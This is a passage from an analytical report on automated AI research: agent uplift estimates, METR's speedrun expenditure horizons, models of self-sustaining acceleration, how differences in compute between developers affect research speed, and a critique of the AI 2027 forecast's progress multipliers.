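An uplift above 2 is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because the pace of research also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Answers in Forethought's interviews implied lower exponents for labour, between 0.10 and 0.44, at which the same uplift makes research only 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast.

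Kwa says that compute is tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that alone would raise research input by a factor of about 1.6. By this rough comparison, one year of growth in compute would contribute nearly as much as all the help from coding agents up to mid-2026.

### How much money agents can usefully spend

METR has tested how far agents get on a research problem as they spend more. Its measure, the *expenditure horizon*, is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones.

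The problem came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

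Each agent started from the March 2026 record, a training run of about 86 seconds. It had 32 H100s for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including both chips and its own running costs. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated the agents' best runs to see which gains were real.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300. The person who runs the contest would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, but these produced only 50% to 60% of the speedup. He rejected tricks that work only for one exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target.

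The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human labour instead of $2,500, the horizons fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8. At $10,000 per 1%, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400. METR thinks it may have underestimated the human cost, since it left out the research papers contestants drew on and the time they spent thinking about ideas in general.

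The newer models kept improving roughly with the logarithm of spending, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 helped about as much as going from $4,000 to $8,000.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to all 32 chips. The two human contestants METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, 25 between them. One agent run could spend as much on experiments as both of them together and achieve about as much as one or two human records. The contestants needed much less experiment compute for each improvement, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Paying them for their time, however, would have cost far more than the chips.

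An idea that costs a few dollars to test in the contest could cost millions to test at full scale in a leading laboratory. The agents also worked alone, while laboratories mostly use them with people. METR's six models did not include the newer Fable 5 or Opus 5.

### Easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents might do well at first and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then:

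apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the apples left on the lower branches, which both humans and agents can pick, and the second is those higher up, which only humans can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 20% of the improvements and find those ten times as fast for the same money as a human would. Let one run be the amount of spending with which agents find half of what they can reach:

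| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 10% | 7% |
| 2 runs | 15% | 13% |
| 3 runs | 17.5% | 19% |
| 10 runs | 20% | 50% |

The expenditure horizon in this example lies between two and three runs. A developer would do best to switch from agents to humans after about 1.2 runs, when another dollar spent on agents would yield no more improvements than a dollar spent on humans.

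In this model, two agents do less than two people, even if one agent can be as good as one person. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in early 2026 is worth between a week and a month of professional work, and that running it again adds little. A developer with more chips would exhaust the easy gains sooner but find no others. By contrast, under a parallelisation penalty with a fixed λ, every extra copy adds something, however many there are.

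Their evidence includes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model in two days. About 20 worked, cutting training time by about 11%. The agents in METR's contest gained much less, as the model would predict if the contest's code had fewer easy gains left. In mathematics, Terence Tao says AI has helped solve about 50 open problems from a list of Paul Erdős's questions, and about 600 remain.

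Each new AI model can find harder improvements, so a laboratory that keeps releasing better ones may never notice the limit on what each can find. The theoretical model leaves out any limit on experiments and the new easy gains that human discoveries can create. METR's results fit it only loosely. The agents fell behind humans as budgets grew, but the newer ones were still finding small improvements after spending thousands of dollars.

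### Whether progress can feed on itself

Better agents speed up research, which leads to better agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback is strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster without growth in human labour or compute. In the first loop of their model, AI systems and people improve software efficiency, which makes the next AI system more capable on the same training compute. In the second loop, each advance in efficiency makes the next one easier or harder to find. In most industries, advances get harder to find.

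Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
2. the increase in research effort from one more unit of AI capability
3. the increase in capability from more efficient software

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that index, which makes the third number 6.5 in the units of their formula. The second number must then be more than 1/6.5, which means each point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

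At that threshold, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. With a return of 1, this is just enough to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. If research effort more than doubles each time, growth speeds up.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%. To estimate the real gain, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold uplift since then, as in Anthropic's survey, works out at about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

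The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it applies an engineer's uplift to all research, including the part that depends on experiments. Kwa's 2.83 would give between 6% and 7% per point, and his 1.77 for research as a whole would give less than 4%. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Code output at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. The paper also cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by its models and its staff, in which the models from 2025 did better than the staff half of the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

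The threshold is no more certain. Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows range widely, and the same formula gives a different answer for each:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing about it for METR, call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

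Even if the condition held today, it might not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could run short:

- human labour, as long as some research tasks still need people
- experiment compute
- inference compute, because a better model helps less if there are too few chips to run it
- data
- training compute

The limit on training compute would apply if new algorithms worked well only in large training runs. The paper cites a finding that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold in small models. In an extreme version of the paper's model, better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the training compute available. A developer with more chips would then gain more from the same discovery. But researchers may have found such algorithms only because they expected larger training runs, in which case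 they could look for others when compute stops growing.

Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's peak speed, AI research can at most double its speed. The paper also considers agents that get better at optimising algorithms without getting better at much else.

Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This feedback could keep progress accelerating even if software alone fell short of the threshold. The 15% figure excludes this effect because it assumes fixed compute.

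### What would test the link

The most direct test would extend the one Trammell proposed for groups of agents by also varying their experiment compute. METR could adapt its contest for this, for example with one, ten or a hundred agents and three levels of experiment compute for each. The theories of what limits research predict different results:

- If experiments are the limit, a hundred agents will do little better than ten until they get more chips.
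- If duplicated work is the limit, one faster agent will beat several slower ones even when chips for experiments are plentiful.
- If the easy gains run out, every combination will end up at about the same improvement, and only a better model will get further.

To measure the effect of compute, a laboratory would have to assign compute budgets to its research teams at random, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. Existing differences within a laboratory are a poor substitute. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents spend more than ten times as much as its median researcher, but they may also be better researchers or have tasks that suit agents. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model for safety reasons, and the chips used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving to other models, so the restriction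 didn't test the effect of having less compute.

The problems would also have to resemble frontier research. In the speedrun, an agent can check an idea in minutes, so the contest probably overstates how useful extra agents would be in work that depends on large training runs. A laboratory could include some problems whose answers appear only at larger scale, and repeat the test with each new model.

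Laboratories could publish some useful figures without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the share of research spending that goes to inference and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They found almost no data on the first. If spending on agents grew much faster than the number of advances the agents produced, extra agents would be adding less and less.

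## What a difference in chips does to relative research speed

How much one developer gains from extra researchers depends on σ, which nobody has measured well. Comparing two developers is easier in one respect, because the one with more chips can increase both researchers and experiments in the same proportion, so neither becomes scarcer relative to the other.

### The basic result

Suppose a leader has R times as many chips as a follower. Both have fully automated their research, run the same models and software, and divide their chips in the same way. The leader then runs R times as many researcher copies and R times as many experiments. In the CES formula, this multiplies everything inside the brackets by R^ρ, and the outer exponent of 1/ρ turns that into R:

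[α × (RE)^ρ + (1 − α) × (RL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = R × [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

So the leader has R times the research input at any σ. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. A leader with ten times the chips could build ten laboratories identical to the follower's. Each of its researchers would have as much experiment compute as one at the follower, so a shortage of experiments would slow both equally.

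Ten identical laboratories wouldn't make ten times as much progress, because they would often test the same ideas. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising the total research input to the power λ, which makes the leader's research speed, meaning the growth rate of its software efficiency, R^λ times as high. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an exponent of one half in an economic model of a laboratory, so four times the research compute doubles research speed. Gan chose that value for a scenario and did not estimate it.

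The penalty is smaller if it applies only to researchers, as in the earlier calculations of how many copies are worth running. Two teams with the same idea waste their time, but a well-organised laboratory might notice before both teams ran the experiment. Experiments would then grow by R and effective labour by R^λ. The last column of the table shows the result for σ = 1 and equal weights:

| Leader's chips relative to follower's | Speed at λ = 1 | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.5 if the penalty applies only to researchers |
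|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 times | 5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 times | 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

If σ is low and researchers are plentiful, the last column moves closer to R, because experiments then limit research and the leader can run R times as many.

The same is true if Trammell is right that a laboratory can coordinate only so many researchers at once. Suppose both developers have reached that ceiling, with 100 times today's labour, and the leader has ten times as much experiment compute as the other. With equal weights, the leader is 3.2 times as fast at σ = 1 and 9.2 times as fast at σ = 0.5. A ceiling on useful researchers therefore reduces the leader's advantage only a little if experiments are the main limit.

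### Unequal shares and better software

If the developers use different shares of their chips for research, R should be the ratio of their research chips, not of their total stocks. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace of research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Similarly, a leader with four times the chips has no speed advantage if it uses an eighth of them for research and the follower uses half.

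At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 22% more chips for R&D than Anthropic. If both had fully automated their research and divided their R&D chips the same way, OpenAI's research would have been about 22% faster at λ = 1 and 10% faster at λ = 0.5.

A leader may also have software that runs each copy on fewer chips. Suppose it has twice the follower's chips and needs half as many for each copy. It can then run four times as many researchers but only twice as many experiments. If the follower has 100 times today's labour and today's experiment compute, the leader's advantage before the parallelisation penalty depends on σ:

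| σ | Leader's research input relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.2 |
| 0.83 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 2.58 | 3.9 |

The leader's chips alone would give it an advantage of 2, so at σ = 0.5 its better software adds almost nothing. At σ = 0.83, Forethought's ceiling of 32 times today's speed also limits the gain from copies that need less compute. The follower has already reached six times today's speed, so even copies that needed no compute could multiply the leader's advantage by at most about 5.3.

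Some evidence suggests that cheaper copies would not help much at present. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which AI makes models cheaper to run and so provides more AI labour to improve them. They think this loop is weak for now, because agents gained little from extra spending in METR's speedrun results. The loop would disappear if extra spending on agents achieved nothing.

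Other kinds of software help more when experiments are scarce. If a leader with twice the chips also has software that halves the compute needed for each experiment and each copy, its advantage in research input is fourfold at any σ. Better research taste can have a similar effect. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a more capable AI gets more research work only out of inference compute, but Jaffe and Sherburn argue that it also gets more progress out of experiment compute. If the leader has twice the chips and its researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, its advantage at σ = 0.5 is nearly fourfold, compared with twofold if its software only reduces the compute each copy needs.

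### Larger training runs

The basic result assumes that twice the compute allows twice as many useful experiments. This assumption fails if only near-frontier experiments count and the leader also trains larger models. In Whitfill and Wu's definition, the number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. A leader that uses R times as much compute for both research and training can therefore run the same number of near-frontier experiments as the follower. Better algorithms don't raise the number either, because they increase the effective amount of both kinds of compute by the same factor.

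The leader still has R times as many researchers, but how much they help depends on σ. If the leader has ten times the follower's chips, and the follower has 100 times today's labour, the ratio of the leader's research input to the follower's is close to 1 at σ = 0.5, 1.2 at σ = 0.71, 1.7 at σ = 0.83 and 3.2 at σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated that σ for this version was close to zero, in which case ten times the chips would not make research any faster. That estimate has serious problems, but it shows how far the result could be from R^λ.

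A leader in this position has chosen larger models over faster research. Suppose the follower uses 30 units of compute for its largest training run and 10 for experiments, and the leader has 400 units for the same two purposes:

| Leader's training run | Leader's experiment compute | Near-frontier experiments relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 300 | 9 |
| 30 | 370 | 37 |

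The leader could run 37 times as many near-frontier experiments if it trained a model no larger than the follower's. It would then face the same risk as AutomatedCorp that some of its methods fail at larger scales. It would also give up the more capable models that a bigger training run produces. Those models could be better researchers, although they would usually need more compute to run.

It remains unclear how strictly near-frontier experiments limit research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed.

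### Whether progress is roughly linear in compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) presents the model that Davidson built with Tom Houlden. It simulates one developer after full automation, with compute fixed:

growth rate of software ∝ (L^α × C^(1 − α))^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, C is experiment compute and L is research labour. L grows in proportion to S because better software provides more or better AI researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The formula assumes that σ is 1. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β.

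The simulation starts from the same 900-fold increase in research labour as Forethought's interviews. Davidson and Houlden guess that this makes software progress 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. They get a probability of roughly 60% that software improvements alone then compress more than three years of AI progress into one. They don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

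The model also applies to two developers with the same software. If the leader had ten times the experiment compute and the same labour, its research would be 10^0.3, or about 2, times as fast. But its extra chips would also run more researchers, which raises the figure to 10^0.6, or about 4. The paper uses a slightly different formula to estimate the initial speed-up, applying the penalty only to the number of researchers working in parallel. With that formula, ten times the chips would make research about 6.3 times as fast.

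Some readers expect an even larger effect. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader asked Davidson why the simulation left out growth in compute, which would probably be two- to fourfold a year. A commenter argued in a follow-up that progress after full automation should be approximately linear in compute, so ten times the chips would make it about eight times as fast. The commenter contrasted this with extra compute merely adding half a year of progress per year to the many years AI was already producing.

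Davidson replied that they agreed. He estimated that three times the training compute would double research speed, and that the extra chips for running automated researchers might raise this to a factor of three. He called this "roughly linear", but if the same pattern held for larger differences, ten times the chips would make research 4.3 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

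His estimate is higher than the model's because the leader also uses its extra chips to train better researchers. He estimates that tripling the training compute doubles research speed, which fits the fourfold gain his parameters imply for ten times the training compute. His own check gives a 2.2-fold gain for ten times the training compute. With that figure, tripling the training compute would make research only about 1.5 times as fast, and having three times the chips would make it about 2.2 times as fast in total, instead of 3. Ten times the chips would then make research about five times as fast.

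So the near-linear estimate requires a leader to gain a lot from larger training runs without those runs reducing the number of near-frontier experiments it can do. If experiments have to grow with the training runs, the leader's researchers get better but can't run a larger number of them.

Another reader objected that the model is far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs, and saw no justification for its estimate of the parallelisation penalty. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code and that writing it down lets others try their own numbers. The objection matters a lot for comparing developers, because R^λ depends only on R and the penalty. The paper's range for λ × α is 0.15 to 0.6. If α is 0.5, λ is between 0.3 and 1.2, and ten times the chips could make research 2 to 16 times as fast. The top of that range is implausible, because it would mean that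 doubling all the inputs more than doubles the speed.

### When ideas get harder to find

A faster leader will soon have better software than the follower, and R^λ then no longer gives their relative speed. In a standard formula that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(−β) times research input to the power λ. If β is above zero, each advance makes further growth harder. The leader has already made the easy improvements that the follower has yet to make.

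Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and the leader always has four times the follower's research input. When their software is equal, the leader progresses twice as fast. Once the leader's software is four times as good, improvements are twice as hard for it to find, so the two progress at the same rate, with the leader still ahead.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the general result for a model in which experiment compute is the only input to research. The growth rate of algorithms eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute, regardless of the amount of compute. A developer with ten times as many chips as its rival therefore ends up improving its algorithms no faster if both stocks grow by the same percentage each year. They estimate that, at the current growth rate of compute, half of the adjustment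 takes months. By design, the model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, because labour isn't one of its inputs.

Automated researchers work against this effect, because better software also provides more research labour. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if the leader has R times the chips and its software is *a* times as good, its relative speed is:

R^λ × a^(λα − β)

The outcome depends on r, which is λα/β. Below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, so the leader's advantage in speed shrinks as it moves ahead. If r is exactly 1, the advantage stays at R^λ, and above 1 it grows. The following table uses ten times the chips and the paper's median values for λ and α:

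| r | Speed with equal software | Speed with 10 times better software | Speed with 100 times better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.9 |

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then adjust it in five steps:

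1. Efficiency gains also lead to more capable models, which raises r to 2.8.
2. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4.
3. Compute for experiments stops growing, which lowers it to 3. They make this reduction modest because growth in compute has not increased the number of near-frontier experiments in the past.
4. Researchers can no longer look for easy improvements that work only at new, larger scales of hardware, which lowers it to 1.7.
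5. Returns get worse as software approaches its limits, which lowers it to 1.2.

Each step involves a lot of guesswork, and small changes to any of them would put r below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90% interval extends below 1. They warn that these estimates come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The average λ behind the estimates is 1.4, which would mean that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the warning is right.

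*TasteVal* gives some support for a higher r. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, with full automation, algorithmic progress would sustain itself if the return to researcher quality exceeded about 0.21, for almost any split of spending between researchers and experiments. Their calculation assumes that better models improve taste as quickly in frontier research as they do on the test.

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily until software reaches the limit of what is possible. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. The leader would reach this point first and begin to slow down while the follower was still speeding up, so an advantage that had been growing would shrink.

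Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* covers the case in which r is below 1 but compute keeps growing. It estimates how much automation speeds up software progress. Research labour grows faster because it grows with compute instead of with hiring, and each researcher's productivity rises with training compute to the power γ. Better software also feeds back into research, which multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − r), a factor of 2 at r = 0.5 and 5 at r = 0.8. With Davidson's quick guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing compute for the other half, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

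The calculator uses the growth rate of a developer's compute, not its size, so two developers with the same inputs would get the same answer even if one had ten times the chips. This is compatible with Davidson's view that progress is roughly linear in compute, because the two apply to different periods. A developer that suddenly obtained ten times the chips would speed up at once, but if r is below 1, the effect would fade as it used up the easier ideas. To stay faster, it would have to keep growing its stock of chips faster than its rival did.

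### While human staff still matter

Today, the size of a developer's human staff doesn't depend on how many chips it has. If two developers have equally large staffs and no AI researchers, a difference in chips affects only their experiments. With ten times the compute, the leader's research would be 2 times as fast by Davidson and Houlden's median values, and 2.8 times as fast by the rough formula that Kwa took from Greenblatt.

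AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected an even smaller effect. According to Forethought, they thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies that a developer with ten times the compute of another would be about 1.7 times as fast. But the question was about losing compute, and researchers used to having plenty might not gain as much from ten times more.

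The human staff would still matter just after full automation if AI labour were small in comparison. Suppose both developers have the same number of people, the leader has ten times the chips, σ is 1 and the weights are equal:

| Follower's AI labour relative to its human staff | Leader's total labour relative to follower's | Leader's speed at λ = 1 | Leader's speed at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
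| None | 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| One tenth | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Equal | 5.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Ten times | 9.2 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Once AI labour is ten times the human staff, the leader's advantage is almost as large as it would be with no human staff. This assumes that the AI copies can do everything the staff do. If some tasks still need people, more copies can't make up for a shortage of staff on them, and the difference in chips matters less.

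Developers could pass through this stage quickly. Chan and colleagues counted tokens, as Denain, Ho and Sevilla did, and estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute for about 20 million AI researchers (plausible range 2 million to 200 million), compared with a few thousand human staff. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If the first ones had to think thousands of times longer, as in Forethought's earlier example, a developer might run only a few thousand human-equivalents. AI labour would then roughly equal the human staff, and ten times the chips would make the leader between 2.7 and 7.4 times as fast.

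## How scenario forecasts give leaders and followers different speeds

To compare two developers' research speeds, scenario forecasters have to guess at inputs that nobody has measured, such as each developer's future share of the world's chips and the quality of its AI researchers. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American leader, OpenBrain, has twice as many chips in August 2027 as DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. OpenBrain's AI systems make its software research 25 times as fast as it would be with human researchers only, and DeepCent's make its research 10 times as fast. The forecasters calculated in detail how many chips OpenBrain would have, but they based the multipliers mostly on guesses about how good the AI researchers would be.

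### From chip factories to each developer's stock

Dean starts with the world's stock of AI chips, which he expects to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, factories make 1.65 times as many chips of a given size as the year before, and the chips become 1.35 times as fast for their size. Together, these make the computing power produced each year grow about 2.2-fold.

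Production growth depends on high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that attaches it to the processor. Dean expects capacity for both to double every year, but he expects more difficult manufacturing to reduce that growth by a factor of 1.2. He doesn't expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's advanced production lines in 2023.

Dean then divides the stock between developers, using OpenAI as his example of a leader. Its share of the world's chips rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later. The world has about ten times as many chips by then, so the leader has up to 40 times as many. The estimate of the leader's share is less certain than the estimate of the world total. Dean assumes that one company pulls ahead because its lead brings in revenue for more chips, and he says this assumption carries relatively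 high uncertainty.

China's share of the world's compute stays at about 13%, partly because Dean assumes that the United States enforces its export controls poorly. But China puts 90% of its chips into a single national effort, which then has 12% of the world's compute. The leader therefore has only 1.25 to 1.7 times as many chips as the Chinese effort.

### From copies to a progress multiplier

Dean next works out how many AI researchers the leader can run on 6% of its chips, and lists the results beside the progress multiplier:

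| 2027 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents running researchers | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Total tokens per second | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |
| Progress multiplier | 4 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 |

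Between the first and last quarters, total output rises 3.7-fold and the multiplier rises 500-fold. The chips used for experiments increase about 5.4-fold. Even if research speed rose in proportion to these chips, a factor of more than 90 in the multiplier would remain unexplained.

The gap is wider than this suggests, because growth in chips should not affect the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing a developer that uses AI with one that has the same compute but only human researchers, and more chips speed up both. Nearly all of the 500-fold increase must therefore come from the assumption that the AI researchers get better.

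Dean also gives two different figures for the size of the leader's workforce by the end of 2027. His summary has about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, while his table has 600,000 at about 37 times. Measured as copies multiplied by speed, the workforce in the summary is more than twice as large. By the same measure, the workforce in the scenario grows 2.5-fold, from 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed in March to 300,000 at 50 times in September, while the multiplier on research progress rises from 4 to 50.

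Dean's inputs would allow faster growth. The leader runs its researchers on 2.5 times as many chips by the end of the year, and its model has a fifth as many parameters. If the stored contexts shrank in proportion to the model, the chips could produce 12.5 times as many tokens. He may have given up some of this output to make each copy faster. In any case, correcting these discrepancies would barely change the multipliers, because nobody calculated them from the number of copies.

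### How the forecasters chose the multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each of four kinds of AI system:

| AI system | Multiplier | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, as good as the best human coder but faster and cheaper | 5 | Guesses about how fast coding helps experiments |
| Superhuman AI researcher, the same for all AI research | 25 | Surveys and guesses |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median | 250 | A survey about research taste, extrapolated |
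| Artificial superintelligence, far better than people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | A further extrapolation |

Dean labels his multipliers as quarterly averages, but in the scenario the superintelligent researcher arrives in November and superintelligence in December, so an average of 2,000 for the last quarter is too high.

The figure of 25 shows how compute enters the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland build it up from a company whose human researchers all become 30 times as fast:

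1. Each researcher now has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median guess was that a tenth of the compute would reduce progress to 60% of its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives a speed-up of about 7.
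2. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by 3.
3. Making all of them as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5.
4. Copies of one system share blind spots, which reduces the total by a factor somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95.

The result is 26. (The formula in the first step gives 26%, not 22%, which would raise the speed-up of 7 to about 8.) A separate estimate from Forethought's interviews is 24. A third method, which multiplies guesses for individual improvements, gives 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected that figure because it felt too high.

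The calculation for the later systems does not use compute. The survey Davidson cites, of eight AI researchers who were friends of the forecasters, also asked about research taste alone. The median answer was that a company where everyone had the best researcher's taste would be 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had the median researcher's. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, so its multiplier is 25 times 3.25 squared (about 10), or about 250. Multiplying that by 8 gives 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 8 by reducing a larger number from the same extrapolation to allow for diminishing returns.

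### OpenBrain and DeepCent

DeepCent gets its chips through centralisation. In mid-2026, China has 12% of the world's AI compute, and almost half of that is used by a group of companies led by DeepCent. By August 2027, China's share has fallen to 10%, but DeepCent can use nearly all of it. Its share of the world's compute therefore grows from about 6% to about 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. The summary page of AI 2027 gives a different impression, since it puts the new Chinese data centre alone at 10% and describes that as similar to a single top American laboratory.

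In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. In February, Chinese spies copy the model from about 25 servers in under two hours, giving DeepCent its best model. The theft saves DeepCent the compute needed to train such a model, but DeepCent still has to run it on its own chips. It then trains the model further, and by August its AI systems speed up its algorithmic research tenfold.

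*AI 2027* has DeepCent progressing at half OpenBrain's pace at that point, mainly because it has fewer chips. This doesn't fit the two companies' multipliers, which are 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain. According to the appendix of the takeoff forecast, every company's multiplier is calculated using OpenBrain's human staff and compute, so that the same AI system gets the same multiplier at every company. The difference between 10 and 25 therefore reflects only the quality of the AI. DeepCent's weaker models alone would reduce its pace to 40% of OpenBrain's, and its shortage of chips would reduce it further.

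DeepCent's multiplier of 10 probably comes from its lag behind OpenBrain. The scenario puts DeepCent two months behind in August, and OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June. No published calculation derives DeepCent's multiplier from its chips.

The ratio of the multipliers can also overstate how much faster OpenBrain's software improves than the other company's. Each multiplier compares a company's AI with people working on the same problems, and OpenBrain's problems are harder because it has already made the easier improvements. According to *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 100 would halve the cost of training a given model every few days, but only five to ten times before progress levelled off.

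### Criticisms and revisions

Critics often cite Amdahl's law against such large multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that tasks that still take as long as before limit how quickly a laboratory finishes its experiments, but not how much it learns from them. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research even if people coded no faster.

That reply works only if research taste can improve far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the best possible AI could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people. They argue that researchers' taste shows no sign of levelling off near the top, and that the unexplored part of the range is probably about as large as the known part. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

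They give three replies to critics who think compute drives most AI progress: companies pay their best researchers very well, models have kept improving at a fixed cost, and the people they surveyed expected large gains from better colleagues. The pay and the improving models are independent evidence that researchers matter, although both come from a time when good researchers are scarce. The survey adds little, because the multipliers already depend on it.

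They also expect returns to research to diminish more slowly than Davidson does. In one of their examples, ten years of human research produce an AI as good as the median researcher, and five more years produce one as good as the best researcher, whose work is worth about five times as much. Over those five years, total research doubles 0.6 times while the value of an AI researcher's work doubles 2.3 times, so r is about 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2. If the last stage took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3. At any of these values of r, a leader's speed advantage would initially grow as its software moved ahead, but it would grow much faster at 4.

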